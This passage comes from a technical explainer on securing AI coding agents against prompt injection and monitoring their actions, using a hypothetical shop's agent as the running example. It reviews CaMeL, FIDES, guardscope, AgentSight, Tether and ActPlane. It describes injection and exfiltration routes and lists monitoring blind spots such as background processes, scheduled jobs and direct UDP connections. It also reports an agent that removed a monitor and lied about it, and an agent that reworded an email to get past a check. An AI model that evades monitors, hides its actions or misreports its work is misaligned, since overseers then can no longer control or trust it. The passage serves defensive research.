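| Basic with policies | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES without policies | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES with policies | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The attack figures exclude cases that, in the researchers' judgment, AgentDojo miscounted. They show that, without a policy, hiding text in variables does not stop every attack, because the planning model can still read the variables' contents.

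AgentDojo does not specify which data to trust, so Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. FIDES therefore had labels for every place an attack could come from, which makes the zero less impressive than it seems. An owner who labels real data will sometimes be wrong, and the guarantee does not cover an attack through a field the owner wrongly trusts.

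Costa and colleagues emphasise that FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic planner under the same policies. But an owner who has no protection yet would compare FIDES with the basic planner without policies. In that comparison, completion fell from about 84 to 50 per cent, with the four environments weighted equally.

Part of this loss came from GPT-4o's clumsy use of variables. With policy checks off, FIDES scored 23.7 points below the basic planner when both used GPT-4o, but only 6.3 points below when both used OpenAI's o1, a model trained to reason at length. With policy checks on and using o1, FIDES's lead over the basic planner grew to 16 points.

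CaMeL's designers wrote that their approach "effectively solves the AgentDojo benchmark". *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, June 2026) compared it with nine other defences on five models, including GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but on four of the five models it also reduced the number of completed tasks the most. Two of the other defences, which filter suspicious text, cut completed tasks by between a quarter and a half on every model, and CaMeL cut them by even more on those four. Progent lowered the completion rate by at most 7 points.

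Most of these models were small and cheap, and CaMeL needs a planning model that writes good programs, so the loss may be smaller with a stronger planning model.

Ma and colleagues also had a model rewrite the attacks over six rounds, knowing only whether each attempt had succeeded. The success rate against PIGuard, one of the text filters, rose from 0 to 28 per cent on GPT-4o-mini. Ma and colleagues consider CaMeL immune to such rewriting as long as its policies are correct, because it does not depend on recognising an attack's wording. However, CaMeL's designers concede that users have to write and maintain those policies.

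### When the next step depends on the text

Much of the lost work comes from tasks in which the agent must read something before anyone can know what it should do. Costa and colleagues found that these made up 5 per cent of AgentDojo's office tasks and 10 per cent of its travel tasks, but about 43 per cent of its banking and Slack tasks. For example, some banking tasks require the agent to follow the instructions in a file. FIDES blocks most of them, and its designers regard this as the intended result, because software that tracks only where text came from cannot distinguish a landlord's instruction from an attacker's.

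Such tasks are also the most vulnerable to attack when the agent has no defence. Ma and colleagues sorted user tasks by how much of the decision each left to outside text. On an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent, 87.5 per cent of attacks succeeded when the user let the text determine which action to take, compared with 63.9 and 43.3 per cent in the two categories of more precisely specified tasks.

When the shop's developer asks the agent to fix "the bug described there", much of the task is specified only in the report. During the status-page repair, the agent opened the server list because of a crash and downloaded a package because of what it found in the file. CaMeL's privileged model would have had to include both steps in its plan before anyone ran the code.

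One response is to write longer plans with a branch for each likely event. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), including two of CaMeL's designers, did this in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The average CaMeL program for AgentDojo had about 5 tool calls and 4 branches, while the computer-use programs had about 41 calls and 40 branches. In a typical run, the agent used only about half of the plan.

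Foerster and colleagues report that on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, the design retained up to 57 per cent of a frontier model's performance. That figure is for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and counts a task as completed if any of five separately written plans succeeds. With only one plan, the figure was 28.4 per cent. A deployed agent cannot always make five attempts, because a failed one may already have sent a message or changed a file.

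FIDES did about as well as CaMeL in these tests without having to foresee everything. But it sent the whole history back to the planning model at every step, so it used 29.6 times as many tokens as the unprotected agent, compared with about 1.9 times for CaMeL.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues accept that the loss is real, and advise companies to build agents for particular applications instead of general-purpose agents. The safest coding agent they consider never reads outside code or documentation directly. A quarantined model converts this material into a strictly formatted list of functions, for instance with names of at most 30 characters. This could work for the packages the shop's agent downloads, though the agent would lose the examples and explanations. It would not work for bug reports, because most of a report's useful information is in its description of what went wrong.

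### Harmful values in permitted calls

A fixed plan determines which calls the agent makes, but untrusted text can still affect the values passed to them. Labels on those values help when the harm depends on where a value came from or where it is going, as with Bob's address and the server list, but not when a legitimate value and a harmful one have the same source.

The shop's patch is such a case. A quarantined model has to write it partly from the stranger's report, and the interpreter has to let the program apply it, or the agent could not fix anything. If the report leads the model to add a back door, the patch gets the same label as a harmless one, so a person or another check still has to examine it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a hijacked coding agent doesn't need to download a malicious package. It can add a line that requires the package, and a developer may install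 the package when the code fails to run.

False information can also steer an agent down a branch that its plan already contains. Foerster and colleagues showed this with an advertisement that looked like a cookie notice. The plan included a step to close such notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement, which took it to the attacker's site. They tried comparing the screen with the page's code and asking a second model to confirm each click, but versions of the attack defeated both checks. They argue that an attacker can only misuse actions the plan contains, and that a person can read the plan before the agent starts. This is safer than an agent that might do anything, but it gives little protection if the plan contains a dangerous step.

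The labels can also get lost when agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, including Shumailov (2026), connected three CaMeL agents running on GPT-5.2. The first agent coordinated the work, the second read a database of job applicants, and the third sent messages. A user asked for a summary of the applicants to be sent on Slack. The database contained a planted instruction, which the first two agents' privileged models did not see. But the coordinating agent included the summary in its request to the third agent, whose privileged model treated the whole request as coming from its user. That model then added a step to its program that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

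Peters-Gill and colleagues closed this gap by sending instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 12.9 per cent of cases without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent when each agent used it separately, and 0.0 per cent with the separate channels. The benchmark's attacks therefore rarely exploited the gap, though an attacker who knew about it could target it. Agents completed fewer tasks with the separate channels, but the drop was generally smaller for more capable models.

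### Shell commands

CaMeL and FIDES work best with tools that do one specific thing, such as sending an email. A shell can do almost anything, so a plan that includes one does little to limit the agent. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an assistant that commits to using only find and mv, the commands for finding and moving files. Planted text could still make it search for sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

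In the shop's program, run_tests() runs code that a quarantined model wrote under the stranger's influence, and that code could open data/servers.csv itself. The interpreter would not detect this, because it labels only the variables in its own program. Tracking the data further would require labels in the operating system. The sandbox also lets any program inside it contact the issue tracker through the proxy, which adds the necessary key. A malicious test could therefore post the server list directly to the tracker without the interpreter checking it.

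The owner can close this route by removing the issue tracker from the proxy's list and having the harness, which runs outside the microVM, read reports and post comments. Code in the sandbox could then no longer post anything, though the narrow leak through the choice of packages would remain. *Operationalizing CaMeL* likewise argues that a sandbox and checks on where data came from complement each other.

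### A fixed menu for comments

Once the harness posts the comments, the owner does not have to plan the whole repair in advance. The agent could read the report and work freely in the sandbox, but choose its reply from three fixed sentences, which say that it has fixed the bug, could not reproduce it, or needs more information. Each comment would carry at most about 1.6 bits (log₂ 3), so the agent could not paste the server list into a reply even if the stranger completely deceived it. Both harmless repairs would still succeed, including the step where the agent discovers that it needs the file.

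The shop would lose the agent's explanations, and the agent could no longer ask a reporter which browser they used or what was in their basket. For many projects, this would be a good exchange. But if this shop gets many vague reports, the owner may want the agent to ask such questions in its own words. The owner then has to let the agent write free text after reading both the report and the server list, and check that text before the harness posts it.

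## Choosing where to observe and check actions

The harness posts every comment, so the owner can check the text there. But the owner cannot use the harness to observe what a program does once the agent has started it. So the owner has to choose where to observe the agent before deciding what to look for.

### One script observed from four positions

Suppose that while repairing the status page, the agent writes a script called parse.py and runs it from the shell. The script opens data/servers.csv and then connects to the package registry. The owner could put monitoring software in four positions. A gateway relays requests to tool servers, which are separate programs that offer tools such as a database search. The harness can log and check tool calls. A policy engine inside the agent process can check a call's arguments just before the tool runs. A sensor in the kernel can record system calls,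 usually through eBPF, a Linux facility for running small checked programs inside the kernel.

| Position | What it can record about parse.py | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Nothing, because the script calls no tool server | The whole action |
| Harness | The shell command, the developer's request and whatever the script prints | The file and the connection |
| Policy engine in the agent process | The text of the command | The file, the connection and often the session |
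| Kernel | Python starting, opening the file and connecting to an address | The task, the tool call and the data sent |

The harness may also have the script's text, if the agent wrote it with an editing tool, but the text does not always reveal what the script will do.

A gateway works well for traffic that has to pass through it. *Mandato* (2026) proposes a design in which tool servers accept connections only from the gateway, so an agent cannot reach them any other way, though this guarantee applies only to those servers.

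Zheng and colleagues built ActPlane to enforce developers' rules in the kernel. The rules apply to the agent and every program it starts, including a git commit run inside a script. However, a rule against running git would not stop an agent that wrote its own Git client. ActPlane slowed agent tasks by 1.9 per cent and a demanding software build by up to 8.4 per cent.

### Fifteen paths and eight designs

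*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) lists 15 paths by which an agent's decision can take effect, and eight designs for a control. One design has no control. Three use a gateway: the first covers only tool servers reached over HTTP, the second also blocks direct network connections, and the third also routes local tool servers through the gateway. The other four are the harness's own permission checks, those checks plus a gateway, a policy engine in the agent process, and a control in the kernel.

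They then worked out which paths each design would check. In the table below, "depends" means the answer varies with how the owner sets up the deployment.

| Path | Gateway designs | Harness and in-process designs | Kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool that works only in the harness's memory | No | Yes | No |
| Direct file or network operation by the harness's code | No | No | Yes |
| Program started by a command | No | Yes | Yes |
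| Direct network connection | No, but two designs block it | No | Yes |
| Request through a local helper program | No | No | Yes |
| Call to a tool server over HTTP | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Call to a tool server through its standard input and output | Only if routed through the gateway | Yes | Yes |
| Call to a tool server over another local channel | Only if routed through the gateway | Yes | Yes |
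| Tool that itself calls a tool server | Depends | No | Yes |
| Delegation to another agent | Depends | Depends | Yes |
| Job handed to a scheduler | No | No | Depends |
| Background process that outlives its command | No | No | Yes |
| Model output applied without a tool call | Depends, if direct connections are blocked | No | Yes |
| Request to a tool server other than a tool call | Depends | No | Yes |
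| Request from a tool server back into the harness | No | No | Yes |

Every design without a kernel control, even one that combines a gateway with harness checks, misses five paths: direct operations by the harness's code, local helpers, scheduled jobs, background processes, and requests from a tool server back into the harness. A kernel control could check 13 paths in every deployment and scheduled jobs in some deployments. It would always miss a tool that works purely in memory, but the harness can check that tool.

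The script parse.py uses two of these paths. The harness checks the command that starts the script, but the script opens a direct network connection, and only the kernel control checks direct network access.

A kernel control has wide coverage but gets little information about what it covers. It gets file names, network addresses and the history of each process, but no tool name or session. It also records programs unrelated to the agent.

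The count of five paths depends on how Toyoda and colleagues classified them. Their example of a direct operation is Claude Code's tools for reading and editing files. They argue that a harness has nothing to inspect there, but elsewhere they note that such operations begin with a tool call. A harness could check that call, but not whether the tool's code then did something else. The list may also be incomplete, since the researchers compiled it in discussion with two AI models and did not prove that no other paths exist.

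### What the guardscope runs measured

Most of the table is based on reasoning alone. Toyoda and colleagues tested four of the 15 paths: tool calls over HTTP, tool calls through standard input and output, direct operations, and direct network connections. They used seven tool calls and eight other actions, including writing a file, starting a program, reading credentials and opening a connection.

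The harness replayed the same actions in every run, without a language model, while a separate kernel sensor called Tracee recorded what happened on the machine. Before each run, the test software tried an action that the policy had to refuse, and continued only if the control refused it and logged the refusal. Without this check, a control that had not finished starting would have looked like one that agents could bypass.

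Together, the harness checks and gateway covered all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions took effect unchecked. The kernel design, which used ActPlane, checked seven of those eight, allowing six and stopping one by killing a program as it started. It missed all seven tool calls and one message sent over UDP, a simple network protocol that ActPlane's documentation lists as a gap.

In the derivation, a kernel control covers both kinds of tool call that ActPlane missed. Being in the kernel therefore only sets an upper limit on coverage, and a real product covers less if it has no probe at the right place. The two measured designs both missed the UDP message but otherwise missed different actions. Together they would have checked 14 of the 15 actions, though nobody ran that combination.

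An action counted as checked if it passed through the control, whether or not the control would have made the right decision about a real attack. ActPlane loaded on only one of the three Linux kernel versions the researchers tried.

### How AgentSight joins the two views

If an owner observes at both the harness and the kernel, the harness log will contain the task and the kernel log will contain the connection, and somebody has to work out which entries belong together. A company whose developers use a commercial agent may be unable to change the harness to make this matching easier.

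Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, join the two from outside the agent. An agent's messages to its model usually travel encrypted under TLS, the standard protection for web traffic. AgentSight attaches eBPF probes to the encryption library that the agent uses, and copies outgoing text just before encryption and incoming text just after decryption. Other eBPF probes record new processes, opened files and network connections. AgentSight then links a system event to a model response using three clues:

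- The event came from the agent's process or one of its descendants.
- It followed the response within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- Its details, such as a file name or a command, also appear in the response.

If the model returns the command "python parse.py" and Python starts with that argument 200 milliseconds later, all three clues agree. If the script waits 30 seconds before opening its connection, the connection still belongs to a descendant of the agent, but the timing no longer helps identify which response caused it. After the join, a second language model assesses the combined trace.

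Zheng and colleagues ran Claude Code on three tasks, each three times with AgentSight and three times without. The slowdown with AgentSight was 3.4 per cent for studying a repository, 4.9 per cent for writing code and 0.4 per cent for compiling, an average of 2.9 per cent.

The AgentSight paper also includes three case studies. In one, an agent had to download and build a program whose instructions pointed to a web page with a hidden prompt. The agent then read the machine's list of user accounts and sent it to an outside server. AgentSight condensed 521 events into 37, and the second model flagged these actions as inconsistent with the task. In another case, AgentSight identified an agent that kept running a web search with the same wrong arguments. In the last, six coding agents delayed each other by locking the same files.

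These cases show that the joined trace can contain enough information to explain an incident. They are weak evidence about detection, because one caught attack is not enough to estimate recall (the share of harmful cases a monitor catches), and the researchers did not report how often the second model flagged harmless runs.

### Actions that happen later

*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that this kind of join should miss. An agent writes a script and adds it to the system's schedule. An hour later, the scheduler runs the script, which gives the attacker a command line on the machine. The scheduler isn't a descendant of the agent, and the delay far exceeds half a second.

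AgentLoupe gives each model interaction a label and attaches it to the processes and files the interaction affects. When the agent writes a file, the file gets the agent's label, and a program that later opens the file gets the label too. AgentLoupe used these labels to trace the scheduled attack back to the request that caused it, and to trace a harmful command in one session to an instruction that an earlier session had written into AGENTS.md. Bao and colleagues argue from AgentSight's design that it would fail in both cases, but they did not report testing it on either.

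Their system slowed the three tasks they timed by 4.5 to 8.0 per cent, compared with 1.7 to 4.5 per cent for AgentSight on the same machine. They have not yet measured how many links it misses or wrongly adds. Wrong links could accumulate quickly, because a label that spreads through every shared file would soon connect nearly everything.

### Holding a connection until a check finishes

AgentSight and AgentLoupe explain actions but don't stop them. A control in the kernel can refuse a connection, but it normally has to decide at once, so it cannot wait for another service or a person. Gopalakrishna (2026), in *Connection Escrow*, gets around this as follows:

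1. When a program tries to connect, a small eBPF program notes the destination and the process, then redirects the connection to an interceptor on the same machine.
2. The interceptor reads the first bytes without forwarding them, and sends the details to a verifier in a separate container.
3. The verifier returns a signed decision that applies to that one connection.
4. The interceptor forwards the bytes if the verifier approves. It closes the connection if the verifier refuses or does not answer in time.

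Each approval covers a single connection, whereas an ordinary allowlist would let a program make other connections to the same site. In a test, a program bypassed an ordinary proxy by ignoring its proxy settings and connecting directly, but the interceptor still held the connection. The median delay was 4.3 milliseconds on a single machine with no network delay.

The interceptor can also examine encrypted requests by reading their text at the encryption library, as AgentSight does. Gopalakrishna warns that this works against planted instructions given to a non-malicious agent program but not against hostile code, because the interceptor cannot read the traffic of a program that brings its own encryption. His system blocks such traffic, but the program could evade this block by sending a harmless decoy through the library and the real data another way. AgentSight also cannot read traffic that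 bypasses the library, and it cannot block it.

The shop needs this mechanism less than most, because its microVM can reach the network only through the proxy, which can itself hold or refuse requests.

### What a useful record contains

OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* points out that ordinary security logs mostly show what happened, such as a process starting or a file changing, and defenders have to work out why. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can therefore export the user's prompts, approval decisions, tool results, and the connections its proxy allowed or refused.

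For the script, the shop's combined record might look like this:

```
run and call      run 482-3, tool call 6
requester         developer account dev-04, at 14:02
task              "Fix the bug in report 482"
context sources   report 482 (written by a stranger)
                  status.py (from the repository)
tool call         shell: python parse.py
script            fingerprint of parse.py, written in call 5
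policy decision   allowed by rule 12, policy version 7
system events     python started
                  opened data/servers.csv
                  connected to the proxy
result            finished after 2 seconds, printed 14 lines
```

The fingerprint is a hash, a short value computed from the script's contents. Any change to the script changes the hash, so an investigator can later confirm which version ran.

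Leaving one field out of a log can make a rule impossible to check afterwards. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) proves this for rules that software can check mechanically, such as one requiring a user to approve a certain tool call. If the log does not record approvals, nobody can tell from it whether the agent obeyed the rule, whatever other events it contains. At the shop, if the log left out the files the agent opened, an investigator could not tell whether the agent had read the server list before posting a comment.

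The record should also include refused attempts. Nian and colleagues describe a policy check that blocks an agent's first email. The agent changes the text, gets a person's approval and sends it. A log with only the final email would not show that the agent had reworded it to get past the check.

Fixed fields also make searches more precise. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, searched artificial logs for decisions by policy checks. Every result of a search by field was relevant, compared with 1.3 per cent of results from a plain text search.

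Researchers disagree about whether to record the model's written reasoning. Bindschaedler and colleagues leave it out because its form varies between models, it may contain private information, and some providers' contracts may forbid storing it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends recording it, including the plans an agent rejected. For the shop, the reasoning would help an investigator understand why the agent opened a file, but it could not replace the kernel's record that the agent opened it.

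### Keeping the record out of the agent's reach

An agent that can edit its own log can hide an attack, whether it is under an attacker's control or trying to finish a task. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that an agent running GPT-6 Astra had removed a monitoring component from a user's code and then denied doing so, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra agent removed monitor, then lied*.

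The agent's own account of its work can still be useful if the owner compares it with an independent record. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a system that makes this comparison using separate recorders for tool calls, shell commands and file changes. A verification program writes the resulting score, so the agent cannot grade itself.

Nian and colleagues distinguish four levels of protection. A log may have none, may accept only new entries, may link its entries by hashes, or may also carry digital signatures that outsiders can verify. In a hash chain, each entry eᵢ stores a fingerprint of the entry before it:

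prevᵢ = H(eᵢ₋₁)

If someone changes entry 10, its fingerprint no longer matches the one stored in entry 11. But an attacker who controls the whole log can change entry 10 and recalculate every later fingerprint. The owner therefore needs a copy of the log, or at least of its latest fingerprint, on another machine.

Even then, as Bindschaedler and colleagues explain, the chain protects only what the recorder wrote before the attacker took over. It cannot show that later entries are true or that every action reached the recorder. Bindschaedler and colleagues also publish fingerprints on a blockchain so that organisations that do not trust each other can settle disputes. For a company's internal audits, they consider a hash chain on storage that cannot be overwritten to be enough.

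### Privacy and storage

A complete log is itself a target for attackers. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that it may contain personal data, details of access tokens, and the full task. If the shop logged everything its agent read, the log would contain the server list.

If the repository already holds a file, the owner can store the file's name and fingerprint instead of its contents. For text that exists nowhere else, Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event with its own key, so an auditor investigating three events gets three keys and cannot read the rest. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends setting access and storage time by role. A developer may need the full error messages from a run, while someone whose data the agent used needs only the entries about that data.

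The protection itself takes little space or time. The system built by Bindschaedler and colleagues adds 512 bytes and about 48 microseconds per event, so the 521 events in AgentSight's attack would add about 270 kilobytes. Storing the context can take more space. If every turn adds 5 kilobytes, saving the whole context at each of 20 turns takes 5 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 1,050 kilobytes, while saving only the new text takes 100 kilobytes.

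Deleting logs too early can be worse than paying to store them. Brandy Wityak, an incident responder, reports in Help Net Security's *Shadow AI incident response begins with logs that may already be gone* (2026) that firewall records of outgoing connections are often gone before her team arrives, and that some companies discover they never stored logs they thought they had. The shop's owner should try retrieving the logs of an old run before relying on the archive.

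### A placement for the shop's agent

The shop's owner could observe the agent's actions at three places. The harness would record each tool call and everything it adds to the context, and hold each comment until a check approves it. A kernel sensor inside the microVM would record programs, files and connections. The proxy would log every request to the package registry. All three would send their entries immediately to an append-only log store on another machine.

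The sensor has to run inside the microVM because, as with Cowork, monitoring software outside could not inspect the activity there. The owner chooses the microVM's kernel version, so they can pick one that the sensor supports and that still receives security fixes.

AgentSight matches events by timing, but the shop does not need to because it controls its harness. The harness could start each tool call's command in a new control group, a Linux feature for managing a set of processes together. Programs started by the command normally stay in that group, so the sensor could attach the tool call's number to a connection even if parse.py waited an hour before opening it.

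A separate gateway would add little, because the harness itself contacts the issue tracker. If the shop later adds an outside tool server, that server should accept connections only from the harness.

Code that gains administrator rights inside the microVM could switch off the sensor or send false events. The harness can stop the run if the sensor stops sending events, but convincing false events would be harder to notice. The records from the harness and the proxy would remain reliable, because both run outside the microVM.

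Once the microVM is deleted, a sensor inside it cannot record what happens when a build server later runs a test that the agent changed. If the harness logs a fingerprint of every change it exports, an investigator can at least trace a later incident to the run that produced the code.

The sensor inside the microVM can record that parse.py opened the server list, but not what the script did with the contents. Each package request would also look ordinary in the proxy's log, so the narrow leak through the choice of packages remains. Before the agent posts a comment, the combined record can show that the agent has read both a stranger's report and the server list, but not whether the comment reveals anything from the list.

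## Writing rules that depend on earlier actions

The owner can write rules that use this record to decide whether the agent may take its next action. Schneider's ban on sending messages after reading a file is one such rule, but it blocks the status-page repair because it applies to every later message. A rule can be more precise if the monitor tracks where the file's contents have gone.

### The same upload before and after a copy

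Sistla and colleagues give the example of an agent that may read data/servers.csv for local checks and upload status reports to GitHub, but must not upload the server list. The agent uploads scratch/report.txt, copies data/servers.csv over that report, and then uploads the report again. The two upload commands are identical, so a monitor that judged each command alone would have to allow both or block both.

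Their system, Tether, which comes mainly from Google DeepMind, gives each file a label and updates the labels as the agent works.

| Command | Label of servers.csv | Label of report.txt | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| (before the run) | Sensitive | Public | |
| Upload report.txt | Sensitive | Public | Allow |
| Copy servers.csv to report.txt | Sensitive | Sensitive | Allow |
| Upload report.txt | Sensitive | Sensitive | Refuse |

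The rule only needs to allow the agent to upload a file if its label is Public. If the agent copies the server list to a temporary file and then copies that file to the report, each copy keeps the list's label, so the same rule blocks the report's upload. The agent can still copy a public template to scratch/status.txt and upload it, because nothing from the server list ever reached that file.

Tether also has to account for what the model has seen. When a command prints a file, its contents enter the context, and the agent could write them into any later file or message. Tether therefore keeps a label C for the context as well as a label L for each file. The levels are Public < Internal < Sensitive < Secret. In slightly simplified form, the main updates are:

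copying a to b: L(b) becomes L(a)

reading a into the context: C becomes max(C, L(a))

writing to b from the context: L(b) becomes max(L(b), C)

Under the policy the researchers tested, the agent may upload file b to an outside site only if

max(C, L(b)) ≤ Internal

If the agent prints the server list instead of copying it, C rises to Sensitive and stays there for the rest of the run, so Tether refuses every later upload to an outside site, even of the harmless status.txt. Tether is therefore more precise than Schneider's ban only while the contents stay in files, and is about as strict once the model has read the list.

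### How Tether runs a command on trial

To apply these updates, the monitor has to recognise a copy, whether the agent makes it with the standard copy program, a chain of several programs or a Python script. Tether finds out what a command does by running it on trial:

1. It places a disposable layer over the file system. The command can read the real files, but its changes go into the layer.
2. It records the command's system calls, and a local proxy holds any network request.
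3. It translates the system calls into abstract actions. If a process reads one file and then writes another, for example, Tether treats this as a copy, whichever program did it.
4. It checks the actions against the policy. The proxy forwards a request only if the policy permits everything the command has done so far.
5. If the policy permits the whole command, Tether applies the changes to the real files. Otherwise it discards them.

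The translation assumes that a program's output contains any sensitive data the program has read. If a script reads the server list and then writes only the word "done" to another file, Tether still labels that file Sensitive. If parse.py opens the server list and then contacts the package registry, Tether treats this as uploading the list, even if the script only asked for a package. This assumption causes some false alarms, but without it Tether would need information about how each program computes its output.

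Some programs keep running in the background after their command has finished. Tether pauses them, then resumes or ends them according to the policy. But it stops tracing when the main command ends, so a cautious policy has to forbid background programs.

### What the proofs cover

The policy that Sistla and colleagues tested has 24 rules and many lists of exceptions, so its author could easily leave a gap. The researchers therefore wrote Tether's policy language inside Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs. The monitor runs the same policy definition that the proofs are about.

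They proved seven guarantees for this policy. One is that data labelled Secret never enters the context, however many actions the agent takes. The proof is by induction and assumes the context's label starts at Sensitive or below. Only reading a resource or receiving a network reply can raise that label, and the policy refuses both if the source is Secret. The new label is the higher of the context's label and the source's, both at most Sensitive, so no sequence of permitted actions can raise the context's label above Sensitive.

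A language model wrote the proofs. This is less risky than having a model write the policy, because Lean rejects an invalid proof.

However, the proofs are about abstract actions and assume that Tether translates system calls into these actions correctly. If Tether does not track some way of copying a file, the copy will keep its old label and the agent may be able to upload it, even though every theorem is correct. To find such gaps, the researchers generated random chains of copies, carried them out with many mechanisms, and compared Tether's labels with the correct ones. They also had Gemini 3.8 Flash try to get past the monitor on ten tasks. The researchers fixed the gaps they found, including one involving hard links, which give a file a second name. Gemini's success rate fell from 40 per cent to zero over three versions of Tether, but a different attacker might find other gaps.

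### Tether's results and their scope

Sistla and colleagues replayed recorded runs from MonitoringBenchHonest, a system administration benchmark, and LinuxArena, a software engineering benchmark. In the harmful runs, the agent pursued a harmful goal alongside its ordinary task. They compared Tether with Claude Code's auto mode, in which a language model judges each action. They tested auto mode with its default rules and again with Tether's policy added to its instructions.

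| Monitor | MonitoringBenchHonest: attacks blocked | Harmless runs blocked | LinuxArena: attacks blocked | Harmless runs blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tether | 199 of 199 | 2.3% | 145 of 145 | 5.0% |
| Auto mode | 173 of 199 | 35.3% | 142 of 145 | 5.7% |
| Auto mode with Tether's policy | 164 of 199 | 14.7% | 143 of 145 | 1.7% |

Over both benchmarks, Tether blocked all 344 attacks and 4.7 per cent of the harmless runs. By default, auto mode blocked 91.6 per cent of the attacks and 9.7 per cent of the harmless runs. With the policy, it blocked 89.2 per cent of the attacks and 3.5 per cent of the harmless runs. Auto mode missed attacks hidden inside scripts, because the command line did not show what the scripts would do, and it sometimes gave different verdicts on the same run. But on LinuxArena, auto mode with the policy missed only two attacks and blocked about a third as many harmless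 runs as Tether.

The perfect score covers only runs in which the agent did everything in the foreground and Tether could model every action. Auto mode does not depend on this restriction, so the comparison favours Tether.

The paper also estimates what would happen outside this scope. In 28.2 per cent of the MonitoringBenchHonest runs and 22.1 per cent of the LinuxArena runs, someone would need to inspect content. For example, an agent might make a malicious change to a file it was allowed to edit, which rules about files and connections cannot distinguish from a useful change. Tether could intercept another 36.3 and 71.5 per cent, respectively, by refusing all background programs and database access. That would also stop an agent whose task needs a database, and the paper gives no false-positive rate for this stricter policy.

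The researchers also fitted the policy to the benchmark they tested it on. They had a language model propose rules, tried the rules on the benchmark's runs, and revised them until they no longer blocked too much harmless work. The researchers also used each task's description to decide which files and sites to permit. An owner who writes a policy for a new deployment should therefore expect more mistakes at first.

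Of the 74 harmless runs that Tether blocked, 50 involved unrequested edits to protected files, and seven involved contact with undeclared sites. The researchers consider these refusals correct. The other 17 involved reading sensitive files, often through searches of whole folders. Such a search opens every file it can reach, and Tether cannot tell from the system calls whether any of the text mattered to the agent.

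This could easily happen in the shop. When the agent searches the code for the rounding function, it may also open data/servers.csv, and Tether would then block its uploads. The shop's default permission profile avoids the problem by leaving the file out of the sandbox.

### How ActPlane keeps labels in the kernel

Tether records system calls with strace, a debugging tool that noticeably slowed the researchers' experiments. ActPlane instead keeps labels in the kernel and updates them while programs execute, without a trial run. Zheng and colleagues measured a slowdown of 1.9 to 8.4 per cent for ActPlane, but no rule fired during those measurements, so the figures include only the slowdown from checking.

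If a process reads a .env file, ActPlane can give it a label, which then spreads to the programs it starts and the files it writes. A rule can refuse network connections from any process with that label. ActPlane's rules can also depend on the order of events. Adapted to the shop, one of the paper's examples would look like this:

```
rule tests-before-commit:
  kill exec "git" "commit"
    if AGENT
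    unless after exec "pytest" exits 0
    since write "**/*.py"
  because "Run the tests again before committing."
```

Here pytest runs the shop's tests, and "exits 0" means that it finished successfully. The line beginning with "since" prevents the agent from running the tests, changing the code and then committing the untested version. ActPlane can kill the offending program, as it does here, refuse the operation before it happens, or just send the agent a reminder. Because there is no trial, it cannot undo changes that a command made before the refusal.

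The explanation in the last line made the agent much more likely to correct itself. It tells the agent what to do differently, which an ordinary refusal from the operating system does not. Zheng and colleagues tested ActPlane on 190 recorded pieces of agent work, 114 of which broke a rule. ActPlane detected 77 per cent of the violations, and the agent then corrected its behaviour in nearly all of these cases. Without the explanations, ActPlane still detected 75 per cent, but the agent corrected itself in only 31 per cent of those cases.

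ActPlane also wrongly interfered with 18 of the 76 harmless tasks, in 17 cases because the rule was too broad. The researchers had a language model write the rules from developers' instructions, so these errors partly reflect how hard it is to turn English into precise rules.

### Letting the agent add restrictions

ActPlane also lets the agent write rules during a run, because the agent can fill in project details that developers' instructions leave out. To stop it from weakening the owner's rules, ActPlane organises processes into domains. If an agent starts a helper agent in a new domain, the helper's policy is

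policy(helper) = policy(agent) + the helper's own rules

The kernel rejects any change that would remove or alter an inherited rule. It also stops the agent from faking the conditions for an exception. For example, if the owner forbids commits unless the tests have passed, the agent cannot create a label that falsely marks them as passed.

This protects the owner's rules even if planted text deceives the agent, but a deceived agent may choose not to restrict itself. Zheng and colleagues therefore treat only the rules loaded before the agent starts as security guarantees. Rules that a cooperative agent sets for itself help it avoid mistakes.

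ActPlane was tested with preloaded rules on OpenAgentSafety, a benchmark of 361 office and personal-assistant tasks. A model read each task's description and wrote the rules before the agent started. Without ActPlane, the agent did something unsafe in 106 tasks. ActPlane stopped it in 78 of these, or 74 per cent. It also intervened in 16 per cent of the tasks that the agent had completed safely without it.

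The task instructions in this benchmark include the unsafe action, so the model that wrote the rules had a description of what to prevent. But in the shop, the harmful request is in a stranger's report, and a model given only the developer's request would have no information about it. The owner would have to forbid the flow from data/servers.csv to the issue tracker in advance.

### Trigger-and-check rules in the harness

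A harness can enforce simpler rules without help from the kernel. In Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. In the main example, a user asks an agent to transfer 100 dollars to Bob:

| Part of the rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The agent is about to make a transfer |
| Check | The recipient is not a family member |
| Response | Ask the user to confirm |

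A rule can also respond by stopping the agent, running a fixed action, or having the model reconsider. The harness evaluates the rules before an action, after its result, and when the agent finishes. A rule's check is an ordinary function that can receive the user's request and the run so far, so it can depend on earlier actions, but the programmer has to write the code that searches the history.

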